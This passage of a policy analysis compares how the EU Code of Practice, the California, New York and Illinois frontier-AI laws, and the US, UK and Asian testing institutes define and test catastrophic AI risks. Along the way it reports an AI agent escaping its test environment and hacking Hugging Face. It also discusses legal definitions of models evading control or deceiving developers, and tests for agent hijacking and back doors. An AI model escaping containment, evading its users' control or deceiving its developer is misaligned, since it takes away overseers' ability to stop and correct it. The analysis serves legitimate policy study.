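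CDT was more persuasive in disputing the claim that other laws would cover the gap. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing information. The maker may be unable to reduce a bias built into somebody else's model. How far the GDPR applies to a model depends on a case-by-case judgement about whether the model still contains personal data.

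The chairs did not apply this reasoning to every entry, either. The March draft kept harmful manipulation compulsory, even though it used the Commission's guidelines on the Act's ban on manipulative AI to explain what the term meant. This could be defended on the grounds that better models may well be more persuasive, but that defence relies on the link to capabilities, and the existence of other laws then explains little about which risks were compulsory.

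### The objection that the list was too speculative

Hugging Face thought the compulsory list was too long and much of it too speculative. In December 2024 it argued that the first draft neglected the most likely source of large-scale harm, companies putting immature AI into important services. Its examples included a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, and errors in systems that decide who receives welfare benefits. A developer could reduce such risks by documenting a model's limits and giving other companies enough access to test it for their own purposes.

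Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), written just after the third draft came out, accepted only cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers could measure and reduce. It cited a study that found the language models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. On manipulation, it objected that companies would decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and "manipulation". It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard. Without a scientific consensus, it argued, nobody could prove they had assessed these three risks properly. A large company could still produce results that looked relevant, but small and open developers depend on shared, published methods, which did not yet exist.

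Hugging Face therefore proposed moving the three risks to the list for consideration, at least until the first of the reviews that the chairs had recommended holding every two years. It also doubted the chairs' assumption that only a few companies would have these duties, because small teams were increasingly building models that performed as well as the best ones.

Its judgement on loss of control now looks less convincing. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 hacked Hugging Face itself. This was not a permanent loss of control over a model, but it makes the comparison with science fiction hard to maintain. The objection about manipulation remains more convincing. The final entry describes the risk in more detail, but companies still have to devise their own measures and thresholds for it.

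To limit costs for small and medium-sized companies, the final text lets them put less detail in their reports to the AI Office and ask the office for help with outside evaluations. They must still assess all four risks on the list.

Hugging Face and the civil society groups wanted different lists, but both thought the compulsory risks were too similar to the ones large developers had already chosen for themselves. Hugging Face suspected that the drafters had picked the topics those companies were most likely to agree on. In 2024 it had named discrimination and cyber offence as the two entries best grounded in specific harms. When the chairs removed discrimination in March, they disappointed the rights groups and still did not give Hugging Face what it had asked for.

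### What the final text conceded

The critics won a change in how companies must search for risks. The final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the vice-chairs, starts with the Act's five types of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, and derives the four specified risks from them. A company must compile candidate risks under all five types, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also describes. It can no longer wait until a risk to fundamental rights seems foreseeable before considering the subject. This duty is the strongest in any of the four versions for privacy, sexual images, and democratic processes as a separate risk.

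The chairs also made smaller additions. They restored the mention of democratic processes in the manipulation entry. The possible sources of risk now include capabilities that could cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights, and a model's tendency to disregard those rights.

But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, so it is in a weaker position than in either of the first two drafts. The narrower reading of Article 3(65) also remains in the final text's essential characteristics and in the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. A company can therefore list discrimination as a candidate, conclude that older models also discriminate, and stop assessing it.

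The final text also dropped a safeguard. The first draft, from November 2024, would have required companies to do significant exploratory testing, including by qualified outsiders, to find new risks as well as study known ones. The final Code requires open-ended testing and outside evaluation only for risks the company has already identified. If a company wrongly rules out discrimination, the Code does not require anyone else to test for it.

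## How US state laws define catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, and all three laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk. California wrote the definition for SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied it in 2026. It is a closed list, so developers don't have to look for further risks, as they do in the EU.

### The size and source of the harm

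SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

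All of these conditions must hold together. Evading control, for example, counts only if it could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or huge property damage, whereas under the EU Code the loss of control is itself the risk. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the amount of harm next to the three kinds of conduct, as though any one of the four would be enough, but the statute's wording doesn't support that reading.

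The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable developer could anticipate, so a danger that surprised everyone would not count. "Material" excludes remote possibilities, but it is unclear how unlikely a risk must be to be excluded. Suppose a developer put the chance that its model would help cause a pandemic at one in 10,000 a year. That chance would be negligible for most business risks, but if the pandemic killed five million people, it would mean an expected 500 deaths a year. In practice, developers will decide which risks are material, because they set their own thresholds.

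The risk can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so the definition covers dangers before release, including the theft of a stored model. The developer's activity can "materially contribute" to the harm without being its main cause. For example, if a terrorist uses a model to solve the hardest part of the chemistry for a nerve agent and then releases it, the model has contributed to the deaths even though the terrorist is their main cause.

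The $1 billion threshold, the alternative to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, covers intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency could count, though a fall in the value of shares does not. It is less clear whether lost income counts. If a cyberattack closed a region's ports for a week, the lost wages and sales might not be a loss of "property". The July 2025 version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, referred to "rights in money or property", which fits such losses better.

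The July version covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later kept only "single incident", which fits a long campaign of small frauds much less well.

### What the model has to do

Only the weapons entry covers help to a human. The help must be expert-level and concern creating or releasing a weapon, so ordinary chemistry teaching is not covered, even if a student later misuses it. The entry also omits accidents, which the EU Code includes. A pathogen's escape from a vaccine laboratory would probably not qualify, because nobody was making a weapon.

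An important exception excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the exception merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exception would cover a model repeating a published synthesis route, but probably not one diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph.

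The cyber entry is much narrower. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal gang could use a model to find a flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it, with a gang member checking each step. The attack could kill hundreds of patients and still fall outside the definition, because the gang member's checks would count as human supervision. The weapons entry would apply if the same gang used the model's expert help to make a nerve agent.

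Whether this entry applies depends largely on the word "meaningful", which the act also leaves undefined. If the gang member had named a target and gone to bed, the model would probably have acted without meaningful supervision. More misuse will probably fall under this entry as people leave AI agents to work alone for longer.

The wording leaves some room to argue for a wider reading. The legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", and courts must interpret the act liberally, although general statements of purpose seldom override words this specific. The stronger argument is that a developer's thresholds must address capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. Finding and exploiting software flaws takes much the same skill with or without human supervision, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving that capability out. It could more easily justify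 leaving out a study of how much faster human hackers work with the model's help.

The oversight condition also applies to the listed crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretence, most of which require intent. A model that sets drug doses could make an error that killed 60 patients. A human who made the same error might be grossly negligent but would probably not be guilty of murder, so the deaths would count only if they fell under another entry in the definition.

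The most likely category is evading control, which requires neither a crime nor deception. It covers the user's control as well as the developer's, so it might apply to an agent that kept moving money after its user told it to stop, if the losses were large enough.

The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not require a developer to assess the military's lawful use of its model. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which largely repeats a condition already in the definition.

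### The duties that depend on it

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and a large frontier developer as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most duties that use the law's definition of catastrophic risk apply only to large frontier developers.

A large developer's published framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

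Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. The July version would have required companies to publish the assessments.

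The duty to report incidents depends less on the definition of catastrophic risk, because only two of the four kinds of critical safety incident use it. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The remaining two kinds, loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury, though one injured person is enough. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

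As a result, if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under that heading until somebody was hurt. The July version required developers to report the theft itself.

Large developers that break these rules face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The act sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

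The definition also helps determine which employee reports are protected. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, without retaliation. For these protections, the definition covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computation threshold. An employee who wants to report a discriminatory model would normally have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

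SB 53 also uses the term "catastrophic risk" to limit local government, overriding recent city and county rules on how frontier developers manage that risk. This clause would not block a city from regulating a danger outside the definition.

### How California's wording changed

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable listed harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This definition would have written into law the comparison made in a human uplift study.

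The version that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined "critical harm" instead. It kept the comparison only as an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The table compares this version with two versions of SB 53 and the original text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

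| | SB 1047, Aug 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| People killed or seriously injured | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Financial threshold | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
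| CBRN weapons | Creation or use | Expert-level help | Expert-level help | Creation or use |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, including by giving precise instructions | Conducting or assisting | Only with no meaningful human oversight | No separate entry |
| Other crimes by a model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
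| Human role in those crimes | Limited oversight | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight | No meaningful intervention |
| Evading control | No separate entry | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Other harms of similar severity | Yes | No | No | No |

SB 1047 was the only one of the four with an open-ended entry in its list of harms, for "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as the listed ones. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. SB 53 therefore covers fewer dangers than SB 1047 would have, although its lighter burden on developers might have been a reason to cover more.

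Newsom had agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed SB 53 further between July and September to meet opponents' concerns. They tightened definitions, added exceptions, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

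Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the definition, but this probably matters less than it seems. Developers assess broad scenarios such as an engineered pandemic, and few of these would foreseeably injure 70 people but never 101. Removing "assist" from the cyber entry excluded a whole kind of misuse, in which a model helps a person carry out an attack.

### New York's two versions

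New York reached the same definition through negotiations between its governor and legislators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would pass agreed changes in their next session. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening proposal was almost a copy of SB 53, and legislators won back some stronger provisions.

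When a human used a model to do harm, the harm counted under the December text only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could have argued that a terrorist's choice to make a weapon was not a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. California's requirement of a material contribution is easier to meet.

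The December text was stricter in other ways. It banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered recklessness and gross negligence, so it would have been more likely to apply to the fatal dosing error.

Governor Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it was signed, which was about a week before Hochul signed the replacement, so New York may technically have had the stricter law for a few days.

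The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, including the three exceptions and the exclusion of share values. The amendment therefore widened New York's list by lowering the casualty threshold, adding evasion of control, and removing the three-part test for human misuse. But it also cut the crimes to California's short list and dropped the ban on unsafe releases, which was probably the greatest loss for supporters of the original.

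The duties still differ from California's in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. To submit summaries of internal-use risks on an alternative schedule, they need the agreement of a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can also make rules to carry out the act. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

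### Illinois and the spread of one definition

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same harm thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct and the same three exceptions. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists fraud among the crimes, but the statute refers only to theft by false pretence, which covers some but not all fraud.

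Illinois's main addition is that, from 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions where necessary. An audit could reveal that a company promised to test for weapons risks and didn't, but the auditor has no mandate to fault a company for ignoring cyberattacks directed by humans.

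Lawyers describe the combined effect of the three states' laws differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while DWT sees a common template that has in effect become a national standard. DWT is right about the definition, because a developer can use one list of catastrophic risks in all three states. The requirements differ on audits, reporting deadlines and which agencies developers deal with. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois, so a gap in California's wording now has effects well beyond California.

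### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, all three definitions. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind, and DWT's analysis of the New York act describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would need a favorable court ruling or an act of Congress. The administration has also proposed that federal law override state rules on AI development.

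Members of Congress have drafted at least two bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Frontier-model laws are an obvious target, though their definitions of catastrophic risk could presumably apply again after the three years ended.

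In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators working on a Senate draft wanted to override state AI laws, but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A general duty of care need not depend on a list of conduct like California's, so it could cover the supervised cyberattack that all three states leave out.

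Neither draft affects state law unless Congress enacts it. The states themselves allow a more limited federal role. California and New York may let developers follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Illinois has a similar provision but also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. A federal reporting system that covered only cyberattacks on government networks would probably not qualify.

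## What government testing institutes are told to test

The state laws leave testing to the developers. Several governments also have institutes that test models. The institutes' mandates place no duty on developers, but they affect what a government can learn without relying on what companies tell it.

### From a mandate to a test

An institute's mandate is usually a few sentences in a ministerial statement or a press release. Turning it into tests requires specialist staff and access to models and sometimes to secret information.

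Some risks take many more staff to test for than others. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the tasks the US government has given its AI testing centre, CAISI, would cost $84 million a year. That includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. The estimate includes few staff for tests of general ability, which companies already do well. The government has also told CAISI to test for back doors (hidden behaviour that somebody has built into a model). That work could take many more people, because how to build such tests is still an open research problem.

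Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without asking the developer, but testers need the developer's cooperation to access a closed model, especially if they want a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily offered models to the US centre for testing before release since 2024, and according to the James Madison Institute, many of the other leading developers joined them in May 2026. That month, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no legal authority to make such vetting compulsory.

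Secrecy is the main obstacle to testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. A tester can't score a model's advice on designing a warhead without knowing the right answer, which is classified. CAISI's mandate covers only "unclassified evaluations" and directs it to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. IFP expects the centre to develop tests for weapons of mass destruction jointly with departments that have the expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes giving the centre its own highly secure computers, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign government might try to steal. The division of labour between the centre and the departments may explain why the mandate names biosecurity and chemical weapons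 but not nuclear or radiological weapons, although the mandate gives no reason.

### The American centre's two mandates

The first mandate came from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which the Federal Register published on 1 November. It required NIST to develop benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry out much of this work. The institute's strategic vision, which NIST announced in May 2024, started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. These principles left the institute's staff a good deal of freedom to choose what to test.

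President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks. In the department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

| | From late 2023 | From June 2025 |
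|---|---|---|
| Examples of risks to evaluate | Cybersecurity and biosecurity | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the order's definition of the most dangerous models | Not named |
| Evading human control | In the same definition | Not named |
| Discrimination and privacy | Elsewhere in the order | Not named |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Among the institute's first tasks | Not named |
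| Foreign AI systems | Not a separate task | Capabilities, adoption, back doors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Other countries' regulation | Cooperation on common approaches | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology |

The examples of risks changed surprisingly little. The larger changes were the attention to foreign systems and the loss of the wider order, which had given the institute reasons to work on other subjects. Loss of control is probably the most important omission. The centre may still test for it if the risk is "demonstrable". It would have been hard to argue that it was in June 2025, but this became much easier after the Hugging Face breach in 2026.

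The centre's change of name to CAISSI in 2026 did not change the risks it is told to assess. NIST now describes its tasks in almost the same words as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the centre has published

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on two American models they had tested before release, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Software and AI development was not among the order's examples, but it is relevant to whether models could automate AI research.

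After June 2025, most of the centre's detailed public assessments covered Chinese models. It continued to work with American companies but published less of that work under its own name. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre and its British counterpart had found security problems in the two companies' systems, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. This pattern fits the new mandate, but access probably matters too. The centre can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish whatever it finds, whereas it tests closed American models by agreement with their developers.

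CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how unevenly CAISI tests the named risks. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model in June 2026, and CAISI judged it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

Cybersecurity received by far the most attention. In one test, the model had to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers gave it a vulnerable version and the patch for each flaw, then graded how much control its attack gained. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent of the points, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the American models in this comparison with some of their safeguards switched off, which the public can't do.

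CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help attackers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten of the exploit tasks, where it worked as an agent and was given no stated malicious intent. Testing with the 30 requests alone would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were.

The biology test was narrower. CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model that gave long, useless instructions for growing a pathogen would score as less safe than one that refused, although neither would help anyone. The test therefore provides some evidence about safeguards but very little about how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The report has no separate test for chemical weapons, although the mandate names them.

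It also has no section on back doors or malign influence. The closest test is for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or calendar entry and tries to make the model follow them. This measures whether an outsider can take over the agent, not whether its developer has hidden something in it. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did check how often they repeated Chinese government narratives, so coverage can change between reports under the same mandate. The centre may also run tests it doesn't publish, so a missing section doesn't prove that it didn't test for those risks.

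### The centre in late 2026

The GLM-5.2 assessment is still the latest on the centre's page. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. The story says the centre has stopped publishing its research, which is a little too broad. The centre no longer publishes its findings on particular models, but it still publishes guidance on testing. NIST released the centre's draft guidance on human uplift studies on 24 November, and earlier in the year it consulted on another draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

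The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP estimates the centre's funds for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre is spending over two years. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, partly for rapid tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million to run its core tests for weapons of mass destruction, cyber vulnerabilities, Chinese propaganda and back doors. At its present funding, the centre will presumably have to delay testing for some of these risks.

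Its leadership is also unsettled. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

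Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. The new arrangement doesn't change the list of risks, but it could affect which ones the centre tests first. If the national cyber director helps set priorities, the centre is unlikely to shift its attention from cybersecurity to biology.

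### The June 2026 order on access before release

The government's newer testing scheme also covers only cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump responded by signing an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models reach the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the scheme.

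The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. The government and the developer choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

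The order does not mention testing for biological or chemical weapons, loss of control or manipulation. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order would give the government no special access to it, though CAISSI could still test it under a separate agreement with the developer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best. Those may turn out to be roughly the same models, but the order selects them by their hacking ability.

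Outsiders can't check how the scheme works in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Developers may not learn much more. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that a company has little chance of contesting a designation when the evidence is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

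The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July. If developers now treat the government's agreement as necessary, the narrowest list of risks in American AI policy is also the one backed by the strongest pressure on developers. But the government could raise any concern in private talks, and an unpublished framework may cover more than the order does.

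### The British institute before and after February 2025

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. The government said the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its founding paper listed four areas to evaluate: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

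The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The government stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee about the new name. His examples of the institute's subjects were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). A written statement of the same date added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

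People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle said the work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was alarmed that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's work. He also asked whether anyone else in government would now deal with it.

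Hogarth was largely right about the testing. The institute's first broad set of results, published in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and safeguards, but not bias. Birtwistle was right about the mandate, however, because the founding paper had given the institute a reason to study such harms later, and the government withdrew that reason. "Will not focus on" isn't a ban, but it would discourage managers from starting a bias team.

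The institute's research agenda of May 2025, written under the new remit, divided the work on particular risks into six areas, some of which go beyond the ministers' examples.

| Research area | In the statements of February 2025? |
|---|---|
| Dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology) | Yes |
| Cyber misuse | Yes |
| Criminal misuse | Yes, and the government announced a new team to work on it with the Home Office |
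| Autonomous systems | Indirectly, as risks from the models themselves |
| Societal resilience | Only in a general reference to AI in the economy, society and critical infrastructure |
| Human influence | No |

Other teams worked on methods that apply to many risks: the science of evaluation, safeguards, ways to control a model that might misbehave, and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

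Human influence, which includes persuasion, manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots, is the clearest example of a subject the ministers hadn't named. In 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, to find out what makes a model persuasive. The research comes close to the excluded topic of free speech, but it measured how far a model can change people's minds, not which opinions it should be allowed to express.

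The British institute has been able to add such subjects partly because its mandate gives examples and excludes only two things. The American mandate is just as open on paper, so the more important difference is probably money. The British institute has eight times the budget and can build a team for persuasion without taking people away from biology or hacking.

The change in both countries also seems to be influencing testers outside government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that independent evaluators have begun to shift their work towards national security so that they can develop methods alongside the institutes. If so, bias or privacy problems that the institutes leave out may also get less attention from private organisations that might otherwise have examined them.

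### Asian institutes and the international network

Asian governments have generally given their institutes a broader range of subjects. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluation in September 2024 that lists ten things to check. These include dangerous uses and security, alongside toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and whether people can understand why a system produced its answer. The guide is advice for businesses that develop or provide AI systems, so it doesn't show how much the institute itself tests each of them.

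Singapore chose a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its testing institute. The centre works on testing, safer model design, and ways to verify where content comes from. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. Its early projects concerned bias, privacy, deepfake detection and explaining AI decisions, with an emphasis on India's languages and social conditions. A test for caste bias would fit easily into that programme, whereas the UK government has told its institute not to focus on bias.

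South Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024, has a firmer legal basis than the others. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute and assigns it tasks such as analysing risks and researching evaluation methods. Abolishing those tasks would require amending the act, whereas cabinet members in Washington and London changed their institutes' whole remits by announcement. The act doesn't list specific risks, so the institute can change which ones it studies without an amendment.

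These institutes have to agree on subjects when they test together. The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the European Commission and four other members. India was not a founding member. The network is a forum with no mandate of its own to test particular dangers, and its joint exercises have mostly been about how to test.

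In the first exercise, testers gave an open-weight model from Meta general-knowledge questions and tasks in several languages, and checked for answers that the supplied text didn't support. They wanted to know whether different institutes would get the same results, and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which covered ten languages and five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement and attempts to get round safeguards. In the third exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

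None of the three joint tests focused mainly on biological weapons, although the British and American institutes treat them as a priority. Sharing the questions for such a test among ten members could itself spread dangerous knowledge. Questions about fraud and privacy are easier to share, and a country with few weapons specialists can contribute native speakers of a language the other testers don't know. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

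## The International AI Safety Report and its grouping of risks

Governments that give their testing institutes very different instructions have backed the same review of the evidence on AI risks, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). World leaders asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The Safety Report has no legal force, but officials often consult it, so its sorting of AI risks into three groups could plausibly influence what they ask testers to look for.

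### Who writes it

The UK government commissions the International AI Safety Report (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, provide the secretariat.

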